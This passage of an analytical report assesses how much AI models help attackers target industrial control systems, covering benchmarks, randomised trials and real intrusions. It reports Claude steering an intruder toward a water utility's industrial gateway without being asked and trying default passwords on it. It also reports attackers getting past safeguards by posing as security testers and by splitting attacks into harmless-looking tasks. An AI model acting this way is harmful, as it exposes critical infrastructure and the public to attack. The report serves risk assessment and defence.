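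Forescout's earlier work is a better guide to how hard it is to build a physical payload than the 12 minutes it took to send a network message. Its researchers had used the original exploit in a scenario in which an attacker overrides the safety system of a movable bridge, which the company says required substantial expertise and effort.

The researchers then asked Claude to extend the payloads into an implant, a program that would let them keep controlling the device remotely. This test involved no physical process, but one of the more complex versions Claude tested overwrote part of the controller's permanent storage, and the device never worked again.

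Some attackers would count that as success. Rosso and colleagues found that some crude attacks, including making equipment permanently unusable, require no knowledge of the process. But an attacker who wanted a particular effect would have lost the controller they needed and probably alerted the defenders. They could rehearse on their own device, as Forescout did, but would have to buy replacements for any they destroyed.

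### Whether the model saved the expert anything

Forescout acknowledges that, for now, the same researcher could have adapted the exploit without AI in less time and at lower cost, and still have had a working controller at the end. The company didn't measure this, but if it is right, the uplift for that expert was negative.

Claude completed the final stage with help from a specialist who recognised dead ends and knew where to look in the firmware. Without the specialist, it might have taken much longer or failed, so the experiment doesn't show how much a novice would have gained from using Claude.

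Forescout's main argument is that adapting an exploit to each additional controller could cost much less if models come to need less help, though human researchers can already adapt one to several related controllers in parallel. Attackers can also spread the cost of fitting an exploit to a device across all the sites that use that device. The model's fee of $535.74 for a single site falls to about $5.36 per site if 100 sites have the same controller with the same firmware and the same exposed service. Lin's point that a cyberweapon's cost is spread over very few targets applies much less to an exploit for a mass-produced controller than to a payload for one plant.

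Many attackers wouldn't need the exploit. Forescout notes that several well-known industrial attacks used the controllers' legitimate engineering protocols, and the agents in PLCBench did something similar. An exploit is valuable to an ambitious attacker because it can give deeper control of a device, including its safety functions, but an attacker who has found a controller that accepts changes from anyone doesn't need one.

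### AISI's industrial range

AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, covers more of the attack path than PLCBench, which began at the controller, or the WAGO experiment, which began with a device the researchers owned. The Decoder describes Cooling Tower as a simulated attack on an industrial control system. It has seven steps, some of them on ordinary IT systems.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview could not complete the range. The model got stuck in the IT sections, so AISI noted that the failure didn't necessarily mean it was bad at attacking operational technology. GPT-5.5 also failed at the IT steps, according to The Decoder. These early results therefore provided almost no evidence about whether the models could attack industrial systems.

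A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. As in the company range, AISI had given the model its initial access, and there were no defenders. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

AISI's two posts don't establish whether the model had acquired process knowledge, because AISI doesn't explain in either one what the industrial steps required or how the model solved them. The model may have needed to understand how a cooling system fails, or it may equally have needed only to find the right documents on the network or send valid commands to a controller without much idea of their effect.

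The posts also do not report where the seven unsuccessful attempts ended, so the headline result of 3 out of 10 does not show how hard the industrial part was. If all seven ended in the IT sections, the model finished the industrial part every time it got there, and that part may have been easy. If they all ended in the industrial part instead, the model failed there in 70% of attempts.

Better IT skills could explain the whole improvement, because the newer version also finished the company range, which has no industrial part, more often than the earlier one. The three successes still show that a model can get through both IT and industrial systems in a single attack, at least in a small simulation with no defenders.

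### What the researchers supplied in advance

Each experiment started with something that a real attacker would have to find, buy or steal.

| | PLCBench | Forescout | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Network connection to the controller | The physical controller | Access to the simulated network |
| Help with the device | Public protocol software | Firmware and a working exploit for a similar model | Not stated in AISI's posts |
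| Information about the site | Process description and live readings | None, as there was no site | Not stated in AISI's posts |
| Expert help | Written advice on method | A specialist throughout | None; the model worked alone |
| Defenders or operators | None | None | None |
| Kind of target-specific work tested | Device and some site intelligence, with little process knowledge | Device only | Unclear |

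Getting the network connection in PLCBench takes little effort if the plant has put its controller on the internet. Otherwise, the attacker has to work through the company's network first, which could take a lot of effort. Mythos Preview failed to get past that part of Cooling Tower in April.

The live readings came from the simulation and were always available, so the agent could trust them when checking whether a change had worked. An attacker at a real plant would have to find a source of measurements, and might not know whether it was accurate or up to date. The weaker models nearly doubled their successes with a fuller view, so a poorer view than the standard one would probably have reduced their successes.

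The written advice also helped, though it is hard to tell how much. Zhou and colleagues told the agents to change one thing at a time, record each test and continue after errors. They also told the agents that the goal was achievable, which a real attacker can't know. Someone who already understands how to investigate an unfamiliar controller could write similar instructions, but a novice might not think of them.

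The $535.74 figure greatly understates the cost of the attack in the WAGO experiment because it leaves out the specialist's help and the ready-made exploit that were available to Claude. Another attacker could learn from a published exploit for a similar device, if one existed, but would have to hire a specialist or be one.

None of the three experiments included a group of people attempting the same task without AI, so they measure what models can do but not how much AI helps an attacker. The PLCBench script that started with the relevant addresses is a partial substitute for such a group. It reached every goal in under six minutes, so an attacker who has stolen the right project files and can interpret them may not need an agent to find the addresses. The agent would be most useful to someone who has a connection to the controller but no documents, and who can tolerate abnormal plant behavior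 while the agent experiments.

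## Trials with human participants

Measuring uplift requires comparing how people perform the same task with and without AI. People learn from their first attempt at a task, so researchers give AI to one group and not to another. If they assign people at random, the groups should be alike on average in skill, patience and everything else, so a difference in results that is too large to be chance should come from the AI.

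Meta used a different design in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024). Sixty-two Meta employees, half of them security experts, worked on an attack for an hour with a search engine, then for another hour with a search engine and the company's Llama 3 model. Comparing each person's two hours removes differences in skill between people, but participants had already practiced for an hour when they began using the model. A second group that continued without the model would have shown how much of any improvement came from practice.

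Participants' skill matters because an average across skill levels can mislead. If AI raises novices' success rate by 20 percentage points and doesn't change experts', a sample split evenly between them shows a gain of 10 points, which describes neither group. Time limits also affect the result. Under an eight-hour limit, someone who needs ten hours alone and six with AI would fail without AI and succeed with it, although the AI only saved them time.

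### RAND's trial of 2025 chatbots

The most direct evidence on cyberattacks comes from a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, a US research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 participants, who took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The trial was about attackers below expert level, and its participants included both novices and people with technical skills.

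The participants had eight hours to work on three attack chains, each a series of questions that led them through a complete simulated attack. The work covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so it was mostly about gaining access.

| Result with AI, compared with no AI | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of the easiest chain | 18 percentage points higher | 5 percentage points higher |
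| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |
| Completion of the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |

Despite the 18-point gain, Aguirre and colleagues found that the estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant in either group. RAND's summary gives no confidence intervals, but a hypothetical example shows roughly how wide they might be. Suppose the trial had 40 novices with AI and 40 without, and that 48% and 30% of them finished, respectively. The 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −3 to 39 points, which is consistent with both no benefit and a very large one.

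The comparison between novices and technical participants is even weaker. Their gains differ by 13 points, but with the same hypothetical group sizes and similar completion rates, the interval for that difference would run from about −17 to 43 points. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI may be reducing differences in skill, as other studies have found, but they call the evidence limited.

The trial isn't strong evidence that AI was useless, either. With 40 people in each group, it would miss a true gain of 18 percentage points more often than it would detect one. The harder chains are more informative. Almost everyone failed them even with AI, so the chatbots clearly didn't make most of these people capable of a difficult attack. They might still have raised the success rate from, say, zero to 2%. A trial this small couldn't detect that increase, but it could matter if thousands of people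 tried.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, but didn't help as much with everything that followed. Such help could bring new people into cybercrime but would do little for someone who already knows the basics.

The differences in speed were also not statistically significant, and they were measured only among participants who finished. If AI helped some slower participants finish, their times would make the AI group look slower, and the results would understate the benefit.

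Safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those refused needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured uplift from commercial products with their safeguards on.

### The same challenges with an agent

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported a retest of the same challenges with Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands itself instead of telling a person what to type. Using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, with total usage fees of less than $20.

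The researchers gave Claude Code simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and intervened only when a process hung. They conclude that anyone who can install the tool can now carry out attacks that almost all of the trial's participants had failed to complete.

This result makes the trial's most reassuring finding out of date, but RAND recruited no new participants and randomly assigned nobody to work with or without the agent. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers report separate scores for people alone, AI alone, and people using AI. RAND's two studies provide scores for people alone, people using 2025 chatbots, and a 2026 agent working almost alone, but not for novices using a 2026 agent.

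A simple model shows how much that gap matters. Let b be the chance that a novice succeeds without AI, s the chance that the agent succeeds once it is running properly, and q the share of novices who get it that far. If the rest do no better than before, the uplift is:

q × (s − b)

On a hard chain, b is close to zero. If b is 2% and s is 95%, the uplift is 84 points when nine in ten novices get the agent working and 28 points when only three in ten do. Even the lower figure exceeds the 18 points from the original trial. Chance or slightly different participants could hardly explain such a large change, although a historical comparison is usually a poor substitute for a control group.

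The value of q is unknown. RAND's researchers presumably knew that the challenges had solutions and could recognise a stuck process, while a novice might give up or believe a false report of success. At least one run also had an accidental head start, because one model found and used progress that a different model had left on a target. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning that attackers could exploit systems that somebody else has already broken into.

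The challenges had no active defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests now need them. The June result is now dated, because newer models have solved AISI's Zero Energy range, according to Help Net Security.

### Why people got less from the models

The models in the retest were newer and could also act by themselves. A university contest suggests that both changes matter. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 people in a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest with 17 new challenges. All of them had an AI assistant, so the study can't measure uplift, but the researchers could read the 2,299 messages in which they used it.

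Poor prompts and missing context often held people back more than the model's reasoning did. Skilled participants supplied technical details, while novices tended to write vague requests and repeat them, hoping for a better answer. But some participants who knew little about these contests but had plenty of experience with AI scored competitively, so skill with AI could partly replace skill in security.

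Tang and colleagues also ran four agent systems, each with three Claude models, on the same challenges. The best combination cost $96.32 and scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. The agent's design made a large difference with stronger models, but all four systems did similarly badly with weaker ones.

The weak results in RAND's trial may therefore be due partly to how people used the chatbots, as well as to what the models knew. Researchers who run chemical and biological trials have seen the same problem. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, many interviewees said that participants use AI less than researchers expect. Most thought that participants should have training or experience with AI if the aim is to find the greatest possible risk. An agent reduces the need for this training because it writes its own intermediate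 instructions.

### Hack The Box's 1,078 teams

*Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, from the cybersecurity training company Hack The Box, reports a much larger comparison. It uses results from the company's NeuroGrid contest, which ran for 72 hours in November 2025 and had 36 challenges. Among teams that attempted at least one challenge, 120 used AI agents under human supervision and 958 were human-only. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the human-only teams.

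The teams chose their group instead of being randomly assigned, so nobody can tell how much of the gap came from AI, although Hack The Box calls the contest a controlled comparison. People who can connect an AI agent to a contest platform may already be more skilled or more committed than the average entrant, and many human-only teams may have been casual visitors. The briefing also doesn't explain how the company kept AI out of the human-only teams.

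The size of the gap also depends on how it is calculated. The company's headline figure is that AI teams had a solve rate 3.2 times higher. It also reports average solve rates of 27% for AI teams and 16% for the others, which is 1.7 times higher, but those averages cover only teams that solved at least one challenge. Including the teams that solved nothing gives roughly 20% and 7%, or 2.7 times.

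Much of the remaining difference probably arises because the company calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly anyone solved. Suppose both groups solve one challenge 50% of the time, while the AI teams solve another 5% of the time and the human teams solve it 1% of the time. The ratios are 1 and 5, with a mean of 3, yet the AI teams solve only 8% more challenges overall.

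The advantage shrank to 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams, and the best human team solved all 36 challenges while the best AI team solved 32. RAND's trial similarly found a larger gain for novices. But the cap on scores explains some of the shrinkage, because a team that already solves 80% of the challenges can improve by a factor of at most 1.25.

Two accounts of the same data differ on speed. Hack The Box reports that, across all teams that solved challenges, AI teams were 43% faster than human teams, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were marginally slower on average. Both report that the top AI teams were several times faster than the top human teams.

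Hack The Box has a commercial interest in these results, since its briefing urges security chiefs to invest in the kind of training it sells. Still, a contest with over a thousand teams is useful evidence that AI-assisted teams were performing well by late 2025, and it is much larger than some of the other work with people. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compared a single novice using an AI agent with 29 people from an earlier contest, so its results can't separate the agent's effect from that person's ability.

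### Why trials age quickly

Researchers could in principle repeat RAND's trial for every new model, but they would need new participants each time, because earlier participants would have already seen the challenges. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. Most had run or were running randomised trials of AI, and several explained why the results of such trials are hard to keep current.

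The model can change during a study. A practitioner working on a cybersecurity trial said that the model had started refusing more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer use the earlier version. In a three-month study, early and late participants might be using quite different tools without anyone noticing. The practitioners wanted developers to guarantee fixed versions for the length of a trial.

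People's skill with AI also changes. One practitioner expected that a complete novice would gain little from AI at first but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. A trial of today's users therefore doesn't predict how well people will use the same model in a few years, which developers often need to know when deciding whether to release it.

Control groups without AI are also becoming harder to maintain. A control group limited to "ordinary tools" might once have used a search engine, but many ordinary tools now include AI, and participants can easily cheat by opening a chatbot. If researchers instead compare each model with its predecessor, they may miss the total change. For example, if five successive models each raised novices' success rate by 10 percentage points, each comparison would show a modest gain, even though the total gain would be 50 points.

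The follow-up to RAND's trial describes the chatbots as the frontier models of August 2025 and the agents as the technology of April 2026. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would more than triple in the eight months between the chatbots and the agents.

Retesting old tasks with new models is a cheaper way to keep up, and biologists have tried something similar. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the transcripts of a 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models had often given novices wrong advice. A 2026 model gave the right advice on points where a mid-2025 model had been wrong. Like RAND's retest, this shows that one obstacle has shrunk, but not how many novices would now succeed.

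### No trial of target-specific payloads

No published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps people build a payload for a particular plant. The closest experiment, PLCBench, tested AI agents rather than people.

RAND's participants worked on general hacking tasks, so its results don't show how much AI helps people build target-specific payloads. One of the practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route to harm doesn't rule it out on the others. Nor would a large uplift on one route show that there is any on the others. AI might help people more with industrial targets than with ordinary networks, since few hackers know any process engineering, but it might help them less if the main obstacle is unpublished information about the plant.

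A trial could separate these possibilities by giving every participant the same simulated plant and separately randomizing who gets AI and who gets the plant's documents. If AI helped only the people with documents, its main use would be interpreting site intelligence. If it helped equally without them, general process knowledge or trial and error would be a likelier explanation. Researchers would also want to recruit both hackers and process engineers, because AI could help each group with the part of the job it doesn't know.

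Such a trial would be expensive. It would divide the participants from each profession into four groups, and when RAND divided its participants by skill and access to AI, the groups were already too small to give a clear answer. The practitioners also found specialists hard to recruit, and process engineers are scarcer than the students and IT workers who can take part in an ordinary hacking trial.

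## AI use found in real intrusions

Unlike participants in a trial, real attackers choose their own targets, and investigators have to work out afterwards what the AI did instead of recording its use as it happens. The most detailed public account of AI use near industrial equipment concerns the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, where an intruder broke into the office network in January 2026.

### The campaign in Mexico

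The intrusion was part of a campaign against Mexican government bodies that began in December 2025. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, published its first findings in February. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the attacker wrote prompts in Spanish telling Claude to act as an elite hacker, find weaknesses in government networks and write scripts to exploit them. SC Media reports that the attacker falsely presented this as a bug hunt. Claude flagged requests to delete logs, but the attacker got around that by claiming to be doing authorised security research.

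Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that the hackers stole 195 million identities and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records from nine agencies. TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in a significant evolution in offensive capability*, which covers Gambit's full report, says AI generated and executed roughly 75% of the commands run remotely on the victims' systems.

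Some basic facts about the campaign are unsettled. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* describes a lone hacker, while Live Science describes a small group. Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, discusses the campaign alongside apparently related activity from June 2026, so it may have continued.

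### An industrial gateway in Monterrey

Gambit had recovered a large collection of the attacker's files, and it asked the industrial security company Dragos to examine those from the water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 artifacts, most of them AI-written malicious scripts. The attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion and to write, run and correct the tools, and used OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data and produce structured reports in Spanish.

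Claude's main tool was a 17,000-line script with 49 modules for tasks such as mapping the network, collecting passwords and spreading to other machines. The techniques were all public. Claude improved the script during the intrusion as parts failed. It also turned a basic program for controlling infected machines into a professional one in two days. Dragos thinks AI cut tool development from days or weeks to hours. This is an expert's estimate, because nobody can rerun the intrusion without AI to measure the difference.

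While mapping the office network, Claude found a server that passed data between the utility's industrial systems and its ordinary computers. The attacker hadn't asked it to look for operational technology, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Claude identified the software as an industrial gateway, rated it a valuable target because of its link to critical infrastructure, and recommended prioritising it.

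The gateway's login page required a single password. Claude researched the manufacturer's documentation, assembled a list of default passwords and passwords based on the victim, and ran two rounds of automated guesses. All the guesses failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached a control system or saw any of the plant's operations.

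### What recognising the gateway was worth

Dragos concludes that current models provide no new capabilities specific to industrial systems but make those systems more visible to intruders already in an office network. Its report page, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, adds that the attacker had no meaningful knowledge of OT and that the AI provided it. Far more attackers know IT than OT, so Dragos expects AI to steer some of those who know IT towards industrial targets. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, an alert for water utilities, also warns of a wider pool of attackers.

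Recognising a gateway is a different skill from knowing how to break the machinery. Help Net Security says such attacks have been rare because attackers lack the second skill, yet the same article argues that a model supplies it if it can recognise a gateway and explain its importance. The developers of ZionSiphon already knew that they wanted to attack Israeli water plants but lacked a finished payload, and nothing Claude did in Monterrey would have given them one.

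The knowledge Claude supplied wasn't very hard to find either, since anyone could have looked up the gateway software by name and learned what it was for. But the attacker would first have had to notice one server among many and think it worth looking up, so Claude mainly reduced the attention the attacker needed to spend.

That can still matter a great deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 ordinary intruders a year reach an office network with an industrial gateway on it. If 2% recognise the gateway without AI and 50% do with it, the number who could attack it rises from 20 to 500. If one attempt in 100 causes physical damage, the expected number of damaging attacks rises from 0.2 to 5 a year, even though each attempt is no more likely to work than before. Both readings could be right, because AI could cause more industrial attacks without adding any new industrial capability.

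The example probably exaggerates the effect. Many intruders want money and would ignore the gateway, and those who need AI to recognise a gateway are likely to fail more often than those who don't. Claude's judgement may not be reliable, since one correct identification is little evidence of how often it would mistake an unimportant server for a valuable one.

The artifacts are strong evidence that AI can speed up an attacker's spread through an office network. They also show that AI picked out an industrial target unprompted at least once. They contain almost no evidence about payloads, because an ordinary password stopped the intrusion in what Assante and Lee call Stage 1, before the attacker needed a payload. They therefore give little indication of how well Claude could have designed a physical effect on the water system.

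### AI-written tools for Siemens controllers

In August 2026, five US agencies described attacks on a widely used family of industrial programmable logic controllers (PLCs) in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026). The agencies state as fact that attackers are searching for exposed or poorly protected controllers in the United States and using AI to write exploitation scripts from public information. The attackers disguise these scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. They have also read and changed data in controllers' memory.

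The agencies are more cautious about the purpose. They "assess" that the activity is likely reconnaissance and preparation for disrupting critical infrastructure, and say the attackers may have been changing data to test their tools or prepare for a later attack. The advisory doesn't name a group or a victim, and it reports no physical effect. It lists equipment damage and safety incidents only as possible consequences. Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* also characterizes the advisory as describing mostly reconnaissance and testing, without confirmed destructive attacks.

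The advisory came out in the same month as *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026), which described a spree of attacks on US water systems. Investigators suspected Iran-linked groups of carrying them out. The timing suggests a connection, but the agencies don't make one.

They also don't explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts. They may have evidence they can't publish, such as an attacker's chat logs, but readers have to take the claim on trust. The advisory also offers no measurement to support its statement that AI is "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time needed to develop working tools.

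Some of that reduction came from an older open-source library that the scripts use to communicate with Siemens controllers. With the library, neither the attackers nor the AI had to work out the protocol.

An attacker who can change a controller's data may still be unable to design a physical effect, as many of the failed runs in PLCBench showed. The agencies believe the attackers are reading data partly to understand the target environments, which would mean they are collecting site intelligence. If so, these attackers were closer to a target-specific payload than the Monterrey attacker, who never reached a controller. The advisory doesn't show that they had built such a payload.

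### Refrigeration attacks in France

A cyberattack in October 2026 caused physical damage on a much larger scale. ynet's *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים*, an Israeli news report from early December, says that the attack hit more than 700 French businesses, shut down cooling systems, spoiled food and caused fires, and that it has been linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* describes the targets as supermarket refrigeration systems.

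Whether AI helped the attackers is uncertain. Researchers found possible links between the attackers' tools and servers running Claude, but ynet says that nobody has proved Claude played a part in the attacks. The intelligence company Recorded Future also saw signs that CyberAv3ngers, a hacking group associated with the Guards, uses a program that gives access to several AI models through one interface. An Israeli expert told the US broadcaster NPR that he believed AI had helped the attackers quickly understand how to disrupt industrial refrigeration. This fits the evidence, but the attackers could also have learned about refrigeration in some other way.

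The number of victims suggests that the payload, or most of it, worked at many sites. If it had cost $1 million to develop, that would be about $1,400 for each of the 700 businesses, so an attacker wouldn't need AI to make the attack affordable, though AI might reduce the initial cost. At a November press briefing reported in Head Topics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも*, the chief executive of Dragos said that until about 2021, infrastructure differed so much between countries and industries that attackers had to design every physically destructive attack individually. Where plants now use more of the same equipment, attackers can reuse more of their work.

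An experiment by the Israeli security company Claroty bears more directly on how much work it takes to build payloads. Its researchers used AI to reproduce, in 28 minutes and with little computing power, work on industrial refrigeration systems that had originally taken about half a year. Reproducing the work was easier than doing it the first time, because the researchers knew there was something to find and could recognise it. Forescout's much slower progress with the WAGO controller is also a reason not to generalise from Claroty's result. Similar results from other researchers on unfamiliar equipment would be much stronger evidence than Monterrey that AI makes payloads easier to build.

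### Espionage by GTG-1002

Attackers have used AI much more fully where the payload is ordinary data theft. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to GTG-1002, its name for a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies and chemical manufacturers. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

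The human operators chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own and gave them to several instances of Claude. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and developing an exploit. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The group mostly used open-source hacking tools and concentrated on connecting them to Claude.

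Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. If people would otherwise have done all of it, the labour needed for each intrusion would fall by a factor of five to ten. The real reduction was probably smaller. Claude may have carried out searches that a human team would have skipped, and the operators had to check its results, which sometimes included passwords that didn't work or public information presented as a critical discovery.

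In the GTG-1002 campaign, AI reduced the work of gaining and extending access and of sorting the stolen data. Some targets were chemical manufacturers, but Anthropic doesn't describe any attempt to interfere with a physical process.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that several kinds of attackers were using AI in intrusions by August 2026. A French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. A group in China set up Claude to look for flaws in security products and network appliances, and one of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Criminals linked to the extortion collective ShinyHunters completed some breaches within hours.

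Anthropic found that none of the techniques was entirely new and concluded that the labour had become cheaper. None of its cyber case studies describes a payload built for an industrial plant. The closest case involves criminals who broke into an energy company and claimed they could remotely control the current in customers' electric-car chargers.

### Google's zero-day

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, in a popular open-source system administration tool. The attackers still needed a valid username and password.

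Google reported the flaw to the software's maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that mistakes in the attackers' implementation probably also hindered the attack.

Unlike Anthropic, Google had no record of the attackers' conversations with a model, and it doesn't believe they used its own model, Gemini. It inferred the use of AI from the script, which had long educational comments, a tidy textbook style and a made-up severity score for the flaw. Google has "high confidence" that AI helped discover the flaw and write the exploit, although SiliconANGLE calls this a "confirmed case".

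The evidence that AI wrote the script is stronger than the evidence that AI found the flaw. A person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the script, which would have left the same comments and invented score. Google's argument for AI discovery rests partly on the type of flaw, a mistaken assumption by the programmer about whom to trust. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that language models are good at noticing such errors, while traditional scanning tools tend to miss them. People can notice them too, so the type of flaw makes AI discovery plausible but doesn't prove it.

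### What investigators can and cannot see

The evidence of AI use is very uneven across these cases, and it is weakest for the one with the most physical damage.

| Case | Evidence of AI use | Furthest reported result | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | The provider's records of Claude's activity | A handful of successful intrusions | Data theft |
| Monterrey, January 2026 | The attacker's own files | Failed login to an industrial gateway | None for industrial systems |
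| Google's zero-day, May 2026 | Style and content of the code | Planned mass attack, possibly prevented | Not described |
| Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Statement by US agencies | Attackers read and changed controller data | No designed physical effect reported |
| French refrigeration, October 2026 | Possible links to servers running Claude | Fires and spoiled food | Disruption of cooling |

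An AI provider can see only how people use its own models. In the Monterrey case, Anthropic would have had records of the hacking and OpenAI would have had records of the analysis of the stolen data, so neither company could have seen the whole operation. Attackers can also make their activity look like another customer's, as the French-speaking activist did for a month by using stolen API keys, the codes that give a program access to a paid model. No provider can see what attackers do with an open-weight model that they run on their own computers.

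Providers' records also depend on which activity looks suspicious. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them had used AI for offensive tooling such as malware. That figure covers only users Anthropic caught, and someone who asks for malware is easier to catch than someone who asks why compressors fail. An attacker learning how an industrial process works may look just like an engineering student. The lack of industrial payloads in Anthropic's reports is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that attackers aren't using AI to help build them.

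AI authorship is hard to prove from the victim's side as well. Attackers can delete telltale comments, and so many programmers now use AI that its style in a script is weak evidence of how much it helped. Surveys of victims have a similar problem. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) covers a SANS Institute survey in which 39% of respondents had seen automated scanning and exploitation of exposed industrial devices. Respondents usually can't tell whether a language model is behind an automated attack, and attackers automated scanning long before they had language models.

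The survey does fit the other evidence in one respect. SANS found that attackers got into industrial networks in largely the same ways as a year earlier, but that speed and scale had changed. Internet-connected devices were the fastest-growing entry point, named by 44% of respondents, up from 33% in 2025.

Many of these findings also come from companies that sell protection against the threat. On a page that also advertises its products, Dragos calls the Monterrey case "the first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment", though its analysts found no evidence that the attacker got into that environment. Frenos, another security company, announced that leading models produced workable plans for attacking water and power systems in about 90% of attempts. Yeni Şafak reports that the models worked from supplied information in simulated settings and sometimes assumed access they didn't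 have. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) cites experts, including a senior vice president at a security firm, who say that AI is dramatically lowering the barriers to attacking OT.

A company with a commercial interest can still report true findings. Dragos also criticised the hype about autonomous attacks on infrastructure, and Anthropic published cases in which criminals had got past its safeguards, although it used the GTG-1002 report to argue that defenders need Claude. Victims have interests too, and a government agency that has lost millions of records has an obvious reason to deny it. The attacker's own files, like those Gambit recovered in Mexico, are harder to dismiss than either side's account, but investigators rarely get them.

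## How experts and developers estimate uplift

A company deciding whether to release a model can't wait for investigators to recover an attacker's files, so it has to judge what the model's test scores mean for real attacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) pointed out that no cybersecurity benchmark linked its scores to concrete threats, such as whether a model could help a professional hacker break into critical national infrastructure. Experts have to supply that link from their own judgement, and the published methods differ mostly in how openly they show that judgement.

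### A basket of attacks

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, approach the problem through costs. They work at Google DeepMind, and they argue that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is that it could make the expensive stages of an attack cheap. They propose tracking this much as statisticians track inflation, by choosing a basket of typical attacks and measuring how AI changes the cost of each. The framework has four stages:

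1. Choose the basket. The researchers studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, together with Google's records of past incidents. They settled on seven kinds of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service, intercepting traffic between two parties, zero-day attacks, and two common ways of attacking websites.
2. Find the bottlenecks, which are the phases that cost attackers the most time, effort or knowledge.
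3. Match tests to the bottlenecks. A good test would show how much time AI saves, how often it succeeds, how much skill its user still needs, and whether it can repeat the task on many targets.
4. Run the tests and combine the results into a score for how much the model could cut the cost of attacks.

Most of the 12,000 attempts were probably much less dramatic than they sound. In the published examples, attackers asked for help with researching known flaws, adding encryption to malware, making fraudulent business emails more persuasive, and finding sensitive documents in large data stores. None of the examples concerns industrial equipment. Attackers may not have wanted help with it, but Google, like Anthropic, has difficulty recognising an attacker who asks an innocent-looking engineering question.

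The choice of basket also affects what the framework can measure. Most of the seven kinds of attack in it are defined by how an attacker gets in or spreads. Rodriguez and colleagues list Stuxnet as an example of a zero-day attack, which covers part of how it gained access but not how it sabotaged the centrifuges. If AI made zero-days almost free, a tracker built on this basket could show a steep fall in the cost of attacks like Stuxnet, even if the centrifuge engineering cost as much as before.

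### What ten experts thought each phase would cost

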